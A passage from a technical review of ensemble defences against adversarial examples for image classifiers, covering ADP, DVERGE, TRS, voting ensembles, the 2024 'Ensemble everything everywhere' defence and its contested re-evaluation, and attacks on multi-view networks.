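where CE_k is the ordinary classification loss of member k, F is the average of the members' probabilities, H is entropy (larger when the probabilities are spread more evenly), and α and β are weights.

ED measures the diversity of the members' predictions for the wrong classes. To compute it, one removes the right class from each member's vector of probabilities, scales what remains to length 1, and takes the squared volume of the shape that the resulting vectors span. For two members this is 1 − s², where s is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Suppose two members see a photo of a dog and both give "dog" a probability of 0.90. If one gives 0.08 to "cat" and 0.02 to "truck" and the other does the reverse, s is 0.47 and ED is 0.78. If both give 0.08 to "cat" and 0.02 to "truck", s is 1 and ED is 0. The entropy term is necessary because without it the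 best solution gives the right class a probability of 1, which leaves no probability to spread over the wrong classes.

ED depends only on the members' outputs for the training images. Although the hope was that a perturbation pushing one member towards "cat" would push another towards "truck", nothing in the loss prevents a perturbation from moving all members towards the same wrong class.

Pang and colleagues reported that their ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks reached 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, and 30.4% at 0.02. An ordinary ensemble reached 23.4% and 6.6%. Both budgets are smaller than the standard 8/255 (about 0.031).

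Tramèr and colleagues noticed two odd results in the paper. The ADP ensemble looked more robust than an adversarially trained one in one comparison, and starting an attack from the original image sometimes worked better than starting from a random point. They suspected the attacks had stopped too early. The PGD attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so it could move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget only if every step went in the same direction, with no spare steps to correct a mistake.

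Tripling the step size reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.01 from the reported 48.4% to 26%. Using 50 steps then reduced it to 20%, using 250 steps to 10%, and repeating the attack three times to 7%. A different kind of attack starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and follows the decision boundary back towards the original. It reduced accuracy to 5%, and to 0% after a few repetitions. The original evaluation had used many attacks, but several were close variants of PGD that shared its weakness.

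Pang and colleagues also combined ADP with adversarial training, which raised accuracy under PGD at 0.02 from 32.8% to 36.2%. They tested this with the same ten-step attack, so the small gain is weak evidence.

### Error-correcting codes and low-precision members

Tramèr and colleagues broke two more ensembles that relied on other sources of diversity. One used error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a message if only a few bits are wrong. Each class gets a codeword of zeros and ones, each member learns to predict one bit, and the system returns the class with the nearest codeword. Because each member learns to split the classes into two groups differently, an attack on one was supposed to leave the others' bits intact.

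Its designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5. The second figure should have been a warning, because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image the same shade of grey, which limits any classifier to 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. The designers took the decline in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues traced the masking to the code that merged the members' outputs, which used a numerically unstable chain of exponentials and logarithms. They attacked the raw scores with a more stable loss and reduced accuracy at 0.031 to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, reduced it to below 5%.

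The other defence, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among an ordinary network and two networks that round their weights and activations to a few bits. Its designers tested it with 40 steps of PGD and reported 13.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.1, but they had not designed an attack specifically for the ensemble. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the members' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average, which reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031. Every perturbation allowed at 0.031 is also allowed at 0.1, so the true accuracy at 0.1 can't be above 1.5%. The attack worked because all three networks were easy to fool together, even though attacking the average is a poor match for a majority vote, where fooling two members is enough.

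### Gradients that point in different directions

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, acted on the members' gradients directly. If g_a is the loss gradient of member a, their method minimises

average CE + λ · log Σ exp(cos(g_a, g_b)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of members and λ is a weight, set to 0.5. The logarithm of the sum is a smooth substitute for the largest similarity between any two members, so the most similar pair counts for most. With three members whose gradients are all at right angles, it equals 1.10. If one pair has a similarity of 0.9, it rises to 1.50. The method needs networks built from leaky ReLU units, which pass on a small fraction of negative values. Ordinary ReLU units produce gradients with many exact zeros, which give the training nothing to adjust.

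Kariyappa and Qureshi tested only transfer attacks, computed on a separately trained ensemble with the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03, their ensemble of five ResNet-20 networks kept 50.0% accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks, compared with 8.6% for an ordinary ensemble. At a budget of 0.09, it kept 11.7%. Its clean accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 88.9% for the ordinary ensemble. Without the gradient term, an ensemble that mixed four architectures kept only 10.6% at a budget of 0.03, so varying the architecture alone barely improved robustness.

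### Different non-robust features

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead tries to make the members rely on different non-robust features, following Ilyas and colleagues' account of such features. Suppose the training data include a picture of a cat and one of a truck. The method picks a hidden layer and perturbs the cat picture, within a budget, until member j's activations at that layer resemble its activations for the truck. The picture still looks like a cat but contains patterns that member j associates with trucks. Every other member is then trained to label it "cat", which discourages those members from using the same patterns.

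In symbols, let x be the truck, x_s the cat, y_s the label "cat" and f_j the chosen layer of member j. The altered image x′_j is the z that minimises

‖f_j(z) − f_j(x)‖², subject to ‖z − x_s‖∞ ≤ ε,

and member i minimises the sum, over all other members j, of its classification loss on x′_j with the label y_s.

The members are trained in turn, and the layer changes with each pass through the data. This resembles adversarial training, except that a member is never trained on perturbations made against itself. It can therefore keep non-robust features of its own, which helps it stay accurate on clean images. Training three networks took 10.5 hours, compared with 11.5 hours for adversarial training and one hour for ordinary training.

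DVERGE made the ensemble members fail on different perturbations. At a perturbation budget of 0.03, only 3% to 6% of the successful attacks on one of three members also worked on another. With ADP, 60% to 70% of successful attacks transferred between members. With the gradient-alignment method of Kariyappa and Qureshi, two of the three members still shared more than 80% of their adversarial examples.

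Yang and colleagues then attacked the whole ensembles. For the transfer test, they made 30 adversarial versions of each image on ordinary ensembles and counted the image as correct only if all 30 failed. For the white-box test, they ran 50 steps of PGD from five random starts. These are the results for eight ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Clean images | Transfer, 0.03 | White-box, 0.01 | White-box, 0.03 |
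|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0% | 2.8% | 0% |
| ADP | 93.4% | 0% | 12.7% | 2.5% |
| Gradient alignment | 92.4% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.1% | 65.0% | 56.5% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 74.9% | 70.9% | 48.9% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 85.0% | 76.8% | 72.3% | 40.8% |

DVERGE's gain is large under transfer attacks and small under white-box attacks at the same budget. The contrast is sharper with three members, at 51.0% under transfer attacks and 2.2% under white-box attacks. Attacks on one member rarely fooled the other two, but an attack on all three together succeeded on almost every image. This fits the linear calculation, in which fooling three members with gradients at right angles takes an ℓ2 perturbation only 1.73 times as long as fooling one. Low transfer between members is therefore a poor predictor of an ensemble's robustness against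 an attacker who has its weights.

The transfer results also depend on whether the attacker knows the training method. The accuracy of the eight-member DVERGE ensemble fell from 65.0% to 32.0% when the attacker computed the perturbations on other DVERGE ensembles instead of ordinary ones. Such an attacker can therefore remove about half of the apparent protection without knowing the weights.

The table's white-box accuracy of 2.5% for ADP at 0.03 must be too high, because a white-box attacker can use any perturbation that a transfer attacker can, and ADP's transfer accuracy there is 0%. This discrepancy suggests gradient masking, which Yang and colleagues suspected from a similar one at 0.02.

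Combining DVERGE with adversarial training made ensembles more accurate on clean images than adversarial training alone, and slightly more accurate under transfer attacks with perturbations of size 0.03, but eight percentage points less accurate under white-box attacks. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to limited capacity, since the capacity a network uses for varied non-robust features is unavailable for robust ones.

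### Adding smoothness

The theorems in *TRS* imply that dissimilar gradients help only if the members are also smooth. For each pair of members F and G, its training method adds the penalty

λ_a · |cos(g_F, g_G)| + λ_b · max (‖g_F(z)‖ + ‖g_G(z)‖),

where the maximum is over all images z within a small ℓ∞ distance of the training image. The absolute value corrects a flaw in gradient alignment, which rewards members most when their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Two such members would contradict each other. TRS aims for right angles instead. To find the maximum, it runs a short gradient search around each training image for the point where the gradients are largest.

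The paper compared TRS with its rivals on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.02, using the one-step fast gradient sign method and 50 steps of PGD:

| Training method | One step, 0.02 | 50 steps of PGD, 0.02 | 50 steps of PGD, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 0.1% | 9.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 19.2% | 0.6% | 8.3% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 10.5% | 37.1% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 15.1% | 50.5% |

TRS was less accurate than ADP and DVERGE under the one-step attack but the most accurate under 50 steps of PGD, so a study using only the one-step attack would have favored ADP over TRS. TRS also did best under transfer attacks with large perturbations. At a perturbation size of 0.06, it kept more than 25% accuracy, while every other method fell below 6%.

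Most of the gain depends on where the method penalises large gradients. A version that penalised them only at the training image itself kept 15.7% accuracy at a budget of 0.01, compared with 50.5% for the version that searched the surrounding region. Designers can also apply this kind of penalty to a single network, so some of TRS's advantage may come from smoother members and not from differences between them. Accuracy of 15.1% at 0.02 is too low to be useful, and the standard budget is 1.5 times as large.

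### Members trained on transformed images

Another way to make members differ is to give each one a different version of the image. *ATHENA* (2020) trains many networks, each on data altered by a different transformation, such as a rotation or a filter. At test time, each network receives the image with its own transformation applied, and the system combines the outputs, for example by majority vote.

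Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, studied whether the transformations or the number of networks protected ensembles of this kind. They divided 72 transformations into reversible ones (shifts, flips and rotations) and irreversible ones, such as compression, added noise and blurring. An attacker can compute a perturbation on a rotated image, rotate it back and add it to the original, but a perturbation computed on a compressed image has no exact counterpart before compression.

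For reversible transformations, Liao and colleagues first looked for the weakest member, the one whose adversarial examples fooled the most other members in a small trial. They then attacked only that member and undid its transformation on the resulting examples. On average, 59.7% of PGD's adversarial examples transferred between members, and the ensemble's accuracy fell to 32.6%. Some attacks were less effective because they make the smallest change that fools their target, and that change rarely fools other members. Liao and colleagues therefore computed a perturbation for every member and merged them into one. With DeepFool, an attack that steps to the nearest decision boundary, this reduced the ensemble's accuracy to about 20%.

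Ensembles built on irreversible transformations kept around 50% accuracy under PGD regardless of how their outputs were combined, and adding more members made little difference. Liao and colleagues concluded that the remaining protection came from the irreversible transformations rather than the ensemble. However, they tested these ensembles only with transfer attacks. An attacker could replace each irreversible step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues did against other defences, so the 50% figure probably overstates the ensembles' robustness.

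### Ensembles of adversarially trained networks

In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, only ensembles that used adversarial training kept much accuracy under white-box attacks at the standard budget. At a budget of 0.03, adding members to these ensembles barely changed their accuracy, which was 48.2% with three networks, 48.5% with five and 48.9% with eight. DVERGE without adversarial training improved more, from 2.2% with three members to 10.7% with eight.

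These adversarially trained members learned from attacks on the ensemble as a whole and had the same architecture, so they may have been too similar for extra members to help. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, took networks trained separately with different versions of adversarial training, starting with PGD training, TRADES and MART. To measure how much the networks differed, they attacked each one with PGD and computed the cosine similarity between the perturbations. The similarity was 0.49 between two TRADES networks with different random seeds and 0.37 between a TRADES and a MART network. Networks from PGD training had a similarity of only about 0.2 to either TRADES or MART networks.

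Adding up the scores of the three networks worked less well than using the MART network alone, with 51.9% accuracy against 54.9% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. On the attacked images, the TRADES and MART networks were right about two-thirds of the time, but the PGD-trained network was right only 48.8% of the time and its scores outweighed theirs. A majority vote of the same three networks reached 57.3%. In the linear calculation, an average was harder to fool than a vote, but that calculation assumed members with equal margins and gradient lengths.

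The two figures come from different attacks, and gradient masking may have inflated the one for the vote. To address this problem, Devvrit and colleagues tried the usual attack on the summed scores and also designed new attacks. At every step, one of these finds the members that still classify the image correctly, picks the one that gives the correct class the lowest probability, and changes the image to fool that member. Their strongest attack added this rule to AutoAttack. The vote withstood it better than any single member did, but the vote's designers devised these attacks themselves, and a better attack could lower its measured robustness.

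They next looked for the best three networks in a pool of seven. Attacking all 35 possible ensembles would have been slow, so they attacked only the seven individual networks and counted how many of the resulting adversarial images each group of three would still classify correctly by majority vote. The chosen ensemble classified 59.8% of images correctly under attack at 8/255, but it required running three networks instead of one. Its accuracy was 3.6 percentage points above the 56.2% of the best public single network trained without extra data at the time, though single networks have since passed 59.8%.

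Different training methods accounted for only part of the improvement. Three TRADES networks that differed only in their random seeds kept 56.4% when Devvrit and colleagues summed their scores, compared with 54.1% for one network. With three MART networks, the figure rose from 54.9% to 55.7%. To check whether summed scores had failed because the networks were unequally robust, they also took five training methods whose networks were within 0.7 percentage points of one another. With members this similar in robustness, the choice of consensus rule mattered much less. The best summed ensemble they tested kept 57.9%, and the best vote kept 59.2%.

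### Gains from diversity and gains from size

An ensemble of eight networks has eight times as many weights as one of its members, so some of its advantage could come from size. Pang and colleagues, Kariyappa and Qureshi, and Yang and colleagues compared ensembles with other ensembles of the same size. This is a fair way to compare training methods, but it doesn't test whether one large network with the same number of weights would do better. That question matters most for adversarial training, which, as Yang and colleagues point out, needs larger networks than ordinary training does.

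The evidence is indirect. Dbouk and Shanbhag's single adversarially trained ResNet-20 kept 45.7% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, close to the 48.9% that Yang and colleagues measured for eight such networks at 0.03. The two papers trained their networks differently, so the gap of about three points only roughly indicates how much seven additional networks contribute. Devvrit and colleagues' single TRADES and MART networks kept 54% to 55% accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Across these papers, using a better single network raised white-box accuracy more than adding copies of a weaker one did.

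## The dispute over a defence that combines many versions of one image

A single network can act as its own ensemble if it processes several versions of each image and combines the results. This takes less computation than training several networks, and it resembles human vision, because the eyes take many slightly different glimpses of an object. In 2024, researchers reported that one such defence achieved robust accuracy close to the best on record without any adversarial training. Other researchers then developed an attack that removed most of this robustness, although the first version of the attack contained a serious error.

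### Crops of the attacked image

The centre of the human retina, the fovea, sees much more sharply than the edges, so people look at a scene one region at a time. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, imitated this by cropping each image to a region around the main object and running the network on the crop alone. They call this foveation. They argued that a network behaves almost linearly near an image it recognises. If T is the crop and w the weights of the linear approximation, the score for the right class after cropping is roughly

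w · T(x) + w · T(δ).

Training on objects of many sizes in many positions should keep the first term about the same. The network has had no such training on perturbations, so the second term should shrink.

They tested this on three early ImageNet classifiers and measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label is among the five highest-scoring ones. For AlexNet, the smallest perturbations that worked reduced accuracy from 78.4% to 0.5%. Cropping to the object, using boxes that people had drawn, restored it to 78.0%. Averaging over three crops chosen by a model that predicts where people look restored it to 70.8%.

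The smallest perturbation that fools a network only just crosses the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance can undo its effect. When Luo and colleagues instead gave every image a barely visible perturbation of the same size, cropping raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. The larger perturbations that Crawford and colleagues used mostly survived random crops.

An attack computed on the cropped image again reduced AlexNet's accuracy to 1.8%, but moving the crop slightly restored it to 76.8%. Luo and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since the defender can pick a different crop after the attack. However, they did not test an attacker who expects this and uses expectation over transformation to find a perturbation that survives many crops. A later paper from 2021, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test Time Transformation Ensembling*, also combines versions of an image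 by combining a network's predictions on several transformed copies. It reports consistent gains against strong attacks without retraining.

### Adversarial images shown briefly to people

If repeated glimpses make people robust, people should be easier to fool when they get only one short glimpse. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people images for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each, and followed each image with a series of high-contrast patterns that cut short further processing. The participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

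Elsayed and colleagues used transfer attacks because nobody can compute gradients through a person's brain. They computed each perturbation on ten networks at once, with a layer in front that blurred the image towards its edges as the eye does. The perturbation limit was 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The perturbations were visible but generally too small to change how someone with unlimited time would label the image.

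Any visible disturbance could make people less accurate, so the experiment included images with the same perturbation flipped upside down. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the attacked images than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on the attacked images than on the flipped version. For broccoli and cabbage, 23 of 32 people did worse with the attack than with the flipped version. The effect was weaker for spiders and snakes.

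In another condition, neither answer was right. For example, a participant might see an image of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". With a budget of 40/255, people in all three groups picked the class the attacker had targeted significantly more than half the time, so the perturbations did more than make the images harder to see. The bias was significant only when people answered quickly.

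Elsayed and colleagues suggest two reasons why a longer look helps. Feedback connections in the brain may make people more robust, or people may have weaknesses that attacks computed on ordinary networks don't reach. A longer look also allows more eye movements, and the experiment did not separate the effect of eye movements from the effect of extra processing. The result is therefore consistent with the idea that taking several glimpses protects people, but the experiment did not test that idea.

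### From eye movements to a classifier

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) made the argument from eye movements explicit. Even when people stare at one point, their eyes make small involuntary jumps. The smallest are about 2 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree), which is larger than the finest detail the eye can resolve, about 1 arcminute, so every jump changes the image on the retina. Larger movements shift an object to parts of the retina where vision is less sharp and colour vision is weaker. The standard explanation for the small jumps is that they stop the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that the jumps also make vision more robust, and that the people in the 2018 experiment were easier to fool because they saw only one or a few "frames". Their evidence comes from neural networks, not people.

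The defence makes four copies of a 32-by-32-pixel image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and enlarges them to the same size. It then adds random noise to each copy, shifts the copy by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. The network receives the four copies stacked into one input with twelve colour channels instead of three.

Low-resolution copies remove fine patterns. Suppose each pixel in the smallest copy is the average of an 8-by-8 block of the original. A perturbation that brightens half of the block by 8/255 and darkens the other half by the same amount then disappears from that copy. But brightening the whole block by 8/255 changes all four copies by the full amount. The attacker therefore has to rely on broader changes, but these fit within the same limit on the size of the perturbation.

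The second part of the defence uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each layer, so that every layer makes its own prediction. When they attacked the final output of a ResNet152, most intermediate layers still recognised the original object. Attacks on early, middle or late layers mainly fooled layers in the same part of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore combined the layers' predictions, which they call a self-ensemble.

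Poor transfer between layers does not establish that the layers are hard to fool together, as the DVERGE ensembles showed.

### CrossMax

The third part is CrossMax, a consensus rule meant to stop one very confident predictor from deciding the outcome. It works in three steps:

1. For each predictor, subtract its highest score from all its scores, so that its favourite class gets 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any predictor now gives it.
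3. For each class, take the median over the predictors, and choose the class with the highest result.

Suppose three predictors score an attacked picture of a cat, and the attack has strongly affected the first. The scores below are for cat, dog and car, in that order.

| | Original scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | 2, 10, 0 | −8, 0, −10 | −8, 0, −7 |
| Predictor 2 | 5, 3, 0 | 0, −2, −5 | 0, −2, −2 |
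| Predictor 3 | 4, 3, 1 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, −1, 0 |
| Median | 4, 3, 0 | 0, −1, −5 | 0, −1, −2 |

The original scores average 3.7 for cat, 5.3 for dog and 0.3 for car, so averaging picks "dog". CrossMax picks "cat", with a score of 0 against −1 and −2 for the other two. The median of the original scores also favours "cat", so it would have been enough in this example.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the effect of the subtractions by combining ten ordinary ResNet18 networks and attacking them on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. Robust accuracy was 4% with the median alone, 4% with the first subtraction added and 22% with both. Reversing the order of the subtractions reduced it to 0%.

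The second subtraction has an odd effect. Because it takes the same number away from every predictor's score for a class, the final result for class c is

median(s_c) − max(s_c),

where s_c stands for the predictors' scores for that class after step 1. A class therefore wins if its median score is close to its best score, even if both are low. If all three predictors gave exactly the same scores, every class would end up with 0 and there would be no winner. CrossMax works when most predictors favour the right class, which then has a median and a maximum of 0, and disagree more about the other classes.

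The formula may also explain why gradient attacks work poorly. The result for a class depends on the predictors with the median and highest scores, and these can change with every step of the attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this, and describe it as a cat-and-mouse game for the attacker. But the same property can cause gradient masking, because a gradient that reflects only a few predictors gives little information about how to fool the whole system.

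Self-ensembles use the third-highest score instead of the median, because the early layers are less accurate than the late ones. The exact choice seems to matter little. The notes to an independent reproduction, *self ensembling resnet152*, report a difference of 1% to 2% between using the second-highest and the third-highest score.

### The claimed robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence at 8/255 with the version of AutoAttack for models with random components. These are their results for ResNet152 networks without adversarial training:

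| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked copies only | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| One self-ensemble | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| Three self-ensembles combined | 71.9% | 48.2% |
| Best model on RobustBench at the time | 73.7% | 42.7% |

A small amount of adversarial training raised the results for three self-ensembles to 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and 51.3% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. Both results were higher than those of the best models on the leaderboard.

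The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 images, so the 71.9% result has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The best two CIFAR-100 results come from 512 images and have a margin of about four points.

The same tables also list lower accuracies, measured after each of the two attacks in the test. For three self-ensembles, these fall to 68.8% on CIFAR-10 and 37.3% on CIFAR-100. The gap probably arises because a random model can misclassify an attacked image once and classify it correctly the next time. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe adversarial accuracy as the model's accuracy when it receives the attacked images again, whereas AutoAttack normally counts an image as lost after one successful attack. The lower count penalises random models for errors caused by noise alone, but it is closer to what an attacker could achieve with repeated attempts. By that count, the CIFAR-100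 model did not beat the leaderboard.

They gave two reasons to think that gradient masking was not responsible for the results. First, in a model with some adversarial training, replacing the final selection step of CrossMax with an average reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 57.8% to 39.1%. They would have expected a much larger drop if masking had been responsible, but the model still contained random noise, which could mask gradients by itself. Second, attacks on their models produced changes a person could recognise. One attack, allowed a very large perturbation of 128/255, turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle. Perturbations of ordinary networks look like noise, so this suggested that the model relied on features that people also use.

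### The re-evaluation

*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the defence was not robust. Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many earlier defences, were among the co-authors. Simple diagnostic tests and the shape of the loss around test images indicated that the attacks in the original evaluation were not getting useful gradients.

They dealt with the two likely causes separately. They attacked a version of the model that averaged the layers' predictions instead of combining them with CrossMax, much as Tramèr and colleagues had done with EMPIR. Every layer then contributes to the gradient, and a perturbation that fools the average often also fools the real defence, because both use the same weights. For the noise, shifts and colour changes, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

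In the corrected version of their paper, these steps reduced robust accuracy from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. The final figures have margins of error of six to seven points because only 100 images were tested from each dataset. Even at the upper end of those margins, the model lost more than half of its apparent robustness on both datasets. Perturbations that look meaningful to people are therefore not reliable evidence that a model is robust.

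### The error in the first attack

The first version of the paper, from November 2024, had reported robust accuracy close to zero. Fort (2025) explained in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack had far exceeded its budget.

The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. The code kept the perturbation below 8/255 within each round, but measured it from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the perturbation could grow by up to 8/255 every round. Fort measured about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, more than enough to turn any image a uniform grey.

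Fort found the error while trying to reproduce the attack. Zhang confirmed it on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr publicly acknowledged it two days later. Comparing each final image with its original would have revealed it. Even experienced evaluators can make such a mistake, and a result near zero is easy to accept when so many earlier defences have failed.

After the correction, the defence still has some robustness, as Fort argued, since ordinary networks usually fall to about 0% at this budget. But its 13.6% is less than a third of the 47.9% it had seemed to reach on CIFAR-100.

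### Different models

Zhang and colleagues tested the demonstration code that Fort had released, because the larger models from the original paper were not public. They did not test the combination of three self-ensembles behind the claims of 72% and 48%. Fort objects that the demonstration model was much weaker. He attacked a self-ensemble built from all 54 layers of a ResNet152, with perturbations of at most 8/255, and measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100.

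This is higher than 13.6%, but the two results hardly conflict. They come from different models and attacks, and the margin of error for 13.6% extends up to about 20%. Fort's note does not give the number of test images or describe the attack in detail, and his figure is only an upper bound.

Both sides' results count against the original claim. In the first evaluation, a single self-ensemble kept 46.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100. If the true figure under Fort's own attack is close to 20%, that evaluation overstated robustness by more than a factor of two, and the defence is well below the 42.7% of the best adversarially trained model at the time. Combining three self-ensembles is unlikely to close that gap, because it added only about two points on CIFAR-100. It added 19 points on CIFAR-10, so the claim of 72% on that dataset is harder to judge from tests of smaller models. The re-evaluation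 by Zhang and colleagues still makes that claim doubtful, because the larger model uses the same noise and consensus rule.

*Rethinking Adversarial Examples* (Jabary, 2025), an independent master's thesis, reports similar findings. Jabary built ensembles from the intermediate layers of a ResNet and trained them with noise modelled on human vision. The thesis calls the approach promising but concludes that "zero-cost robustness" cannot be achieved without adversarial training.

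### Attacks that also change what people see

Fort also questions the assumption that a perturbation of 8/255 never changes the correct label. He reports that successful attacks on his stronger model "not infrequently" affected people in the same way. At a lecture in November 2024, he showed the audience two attacked images, one of a house and one of a sea, with a short list of possible classes. Most people classified the house as a road and the sea as a mountain, as the model had. If the perturbation turned the image of a house into an image of a road, the model's answer was arguably right.

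The earlier experiment on people gives this idea some support. Elsayed and colleagues attacked a picture of a cat that already looked a little like a dog, and the more networks they used to compute the perturbation, the more the result looked like a dog. A perturbation that has to fool many predictors may need features that people also recognise. If so, large, varied ensembles would be useful even when attacks on them succeed, because people could notice more of the attacks.

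However, the evidence from the lecture is weak. It consisted of two images chosen by Fort, and CIFAR-100 images are so small that people may struggle to identify them even without an attack. The note describes no comparison with the clean images or with a flipped perturbation, so the short list of classes may have influenced the answers. A proper test would show people a random sample of successful attacks, with these controls and no time limit.

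The original result would hold only if such a test showed a very large effect. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR-100, the stronger attack lowered robust accuracy by 34 percentage points. To offset that drop, people would have to see the wrong class in about 34 of the 100 images.

The argument also seems to conflict with Fort's August 2024 post, *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby*, which argued that people have no general weakness to small perturbations, except when they see an image very briefly. The two views are compatible if a change of 8/255 is not always small. It may be enough to alter what is shown in a blurry picture that could almost be a road, but it would not be enough in a large, clear photograph.

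The comparison with eye movements is also limited because all the copies in this defence come from one attacked image, so each contains some version of the same perturbation. A person who moves receives new light from the scene, and an attacker who can alter only one photograph has no control over the next one.

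## Dataset experiments with several viewpoints and several sensors

Several photographs of an object, or readings from several sensors, should protect a network better than several copies of one photograph, because a perturbation of one input leaves the others unchanged. How much this helps depends on how many inputs the attacker can change and how the network combines them. In the experiments below, researchers altered recorded or computer-generated data, which is easier than interfering with a real object or sensor.

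### Twelve views of one object

In *Adversarial Attacks for Multi-view Deep Models*, Sun and Sun (2020) attacked a network that classifies 3D shapes into 40 classes from twelve images, rendered every 30 degrees around the shape. The same early layers process each image. The network then keeps the highest value of each feature across the twelve views and classifies the shape from these values. Its accuracy on clean images was 94.5%.

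They tried two kinds of attack. For the transferred attack, they trained a separate network on each view, computed perturbations on these networks and gave the altered images to the multi-view network. The end-to-end attack used the gradients of the multi-view network itself. The table gives the highest "fooling rates" they found. In this paper, a fooling rate is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, in percentage points.

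| Views attacked | Transferred attack | End-to-end attack |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.41 points | 1.03 points |
| All twelve | 31.1 points | 62.6 points |

Attacking one view barely changed the network's accuracy, while attacking all of them reduced it to about 32%. Attacking seven views chosen for their importance to the network lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

A simple calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose a system averages the scores of M views, each with a margin of m in favour of the right class. An attacker who controls k of the views has to lower each of their scores by

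M · m / k.

With twelve views, this is 12m for one view, 1.7m for seven and m for all twelve. The real network takes a maximum instead of an average, which should make it easier to fool through a single view. An attacker can add a false feature by altering just one view, though they can't erase features that other views show.

In Sun and Sun's experiments, twelve views gave no clear advantage once the attacker could alter all of them. The end-to-end attack on all views caused a loss of 62.6 points, while single-view networks lost 58 to 69 points. Sun and Sun concluded that multi-view networks are more robust, but they compared the single-view losses with the 31 points lost to the transferred attack. The fair comparison is with the end-to-end attack, because the single-view networks faced attacks computed on their own gradients.

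The attacks were probably also too weak. The iterative versions took up to 100 steps, each only a hundredth of the budget. Tramèr and colleagues found the same flaw in the tests of the ADP ensemble. The one-step attack did about as well as the iterative ones, which is a warning sign of masked gradients or poor settings. A better attack through one view might do more damage than the 1.03 points reported here.

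### Views that report their own uncertainty

A network could protect itself by giving less weight to views it is unsure about. In trusted multi-view learning, the network computes an amount of evidence e_k, never negative, for each of K classes in each view. Its belief in class k and its uncertainty are

b_k = e_k / S and u = K / S, where S = Σ (e_k + 1).

A formula called Dempster's rule then merges the views, and a view with low uncertainty counts for more.

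This works badly if the attack makes a view confidently wrong. Suppose there are two classes and a clean view has 6 units of evidence for the right one and none for the other. Its belief in the right class is 0.75 and its uncertainty is 0.25. An attacked view has 18 units for the wrong class and none for the right one, so its belief in the wrong class is 0.90 and its uncertainty is 0.10. Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 0.69 in the wrong class and 0.23 in the right one. The combined uncertainty is 0.08, lower than for either view alone, although the views contradict each other.

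*Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacking one view in PIE, a dataset of faces, made an existing method much less accurate and also lowered its reported uncertainty. The paper's method, RDML, first trains an evidence network on clean and attacked inputs. This network helps score each feature from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be clean. RDML uses the scores to split each view into a clean part and a suspect part, tries to repair the suspect part, and reduces the weight of whatever still looks unreliable.

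When one randomly chosen view was attacked with a budget of 8/255, RDML's accuracy on PIE fell from 97.8% to 89.0%, while the best rival reached 73.7%. On Scene, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes, RDML's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 48.7%. It beat every rival on all six datasets, by between 0.5 and 15.3 percentage points. The paper overstates the gain on MSRC, a small image dataset, reporting 7.6 points when the best rival in its own table trails by 5.2.

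RDML's accuracy on PIE is another reason to doubt the attack, since it rose from 88.2% at a budget of 0.05 to 94.3% at 0.1. Accuracy under the best attack can't rise with the budget, so the ten steps of PGD must have missed many successful perturbations. The random numbers RDML uses to score features may have made the gradients less useful.

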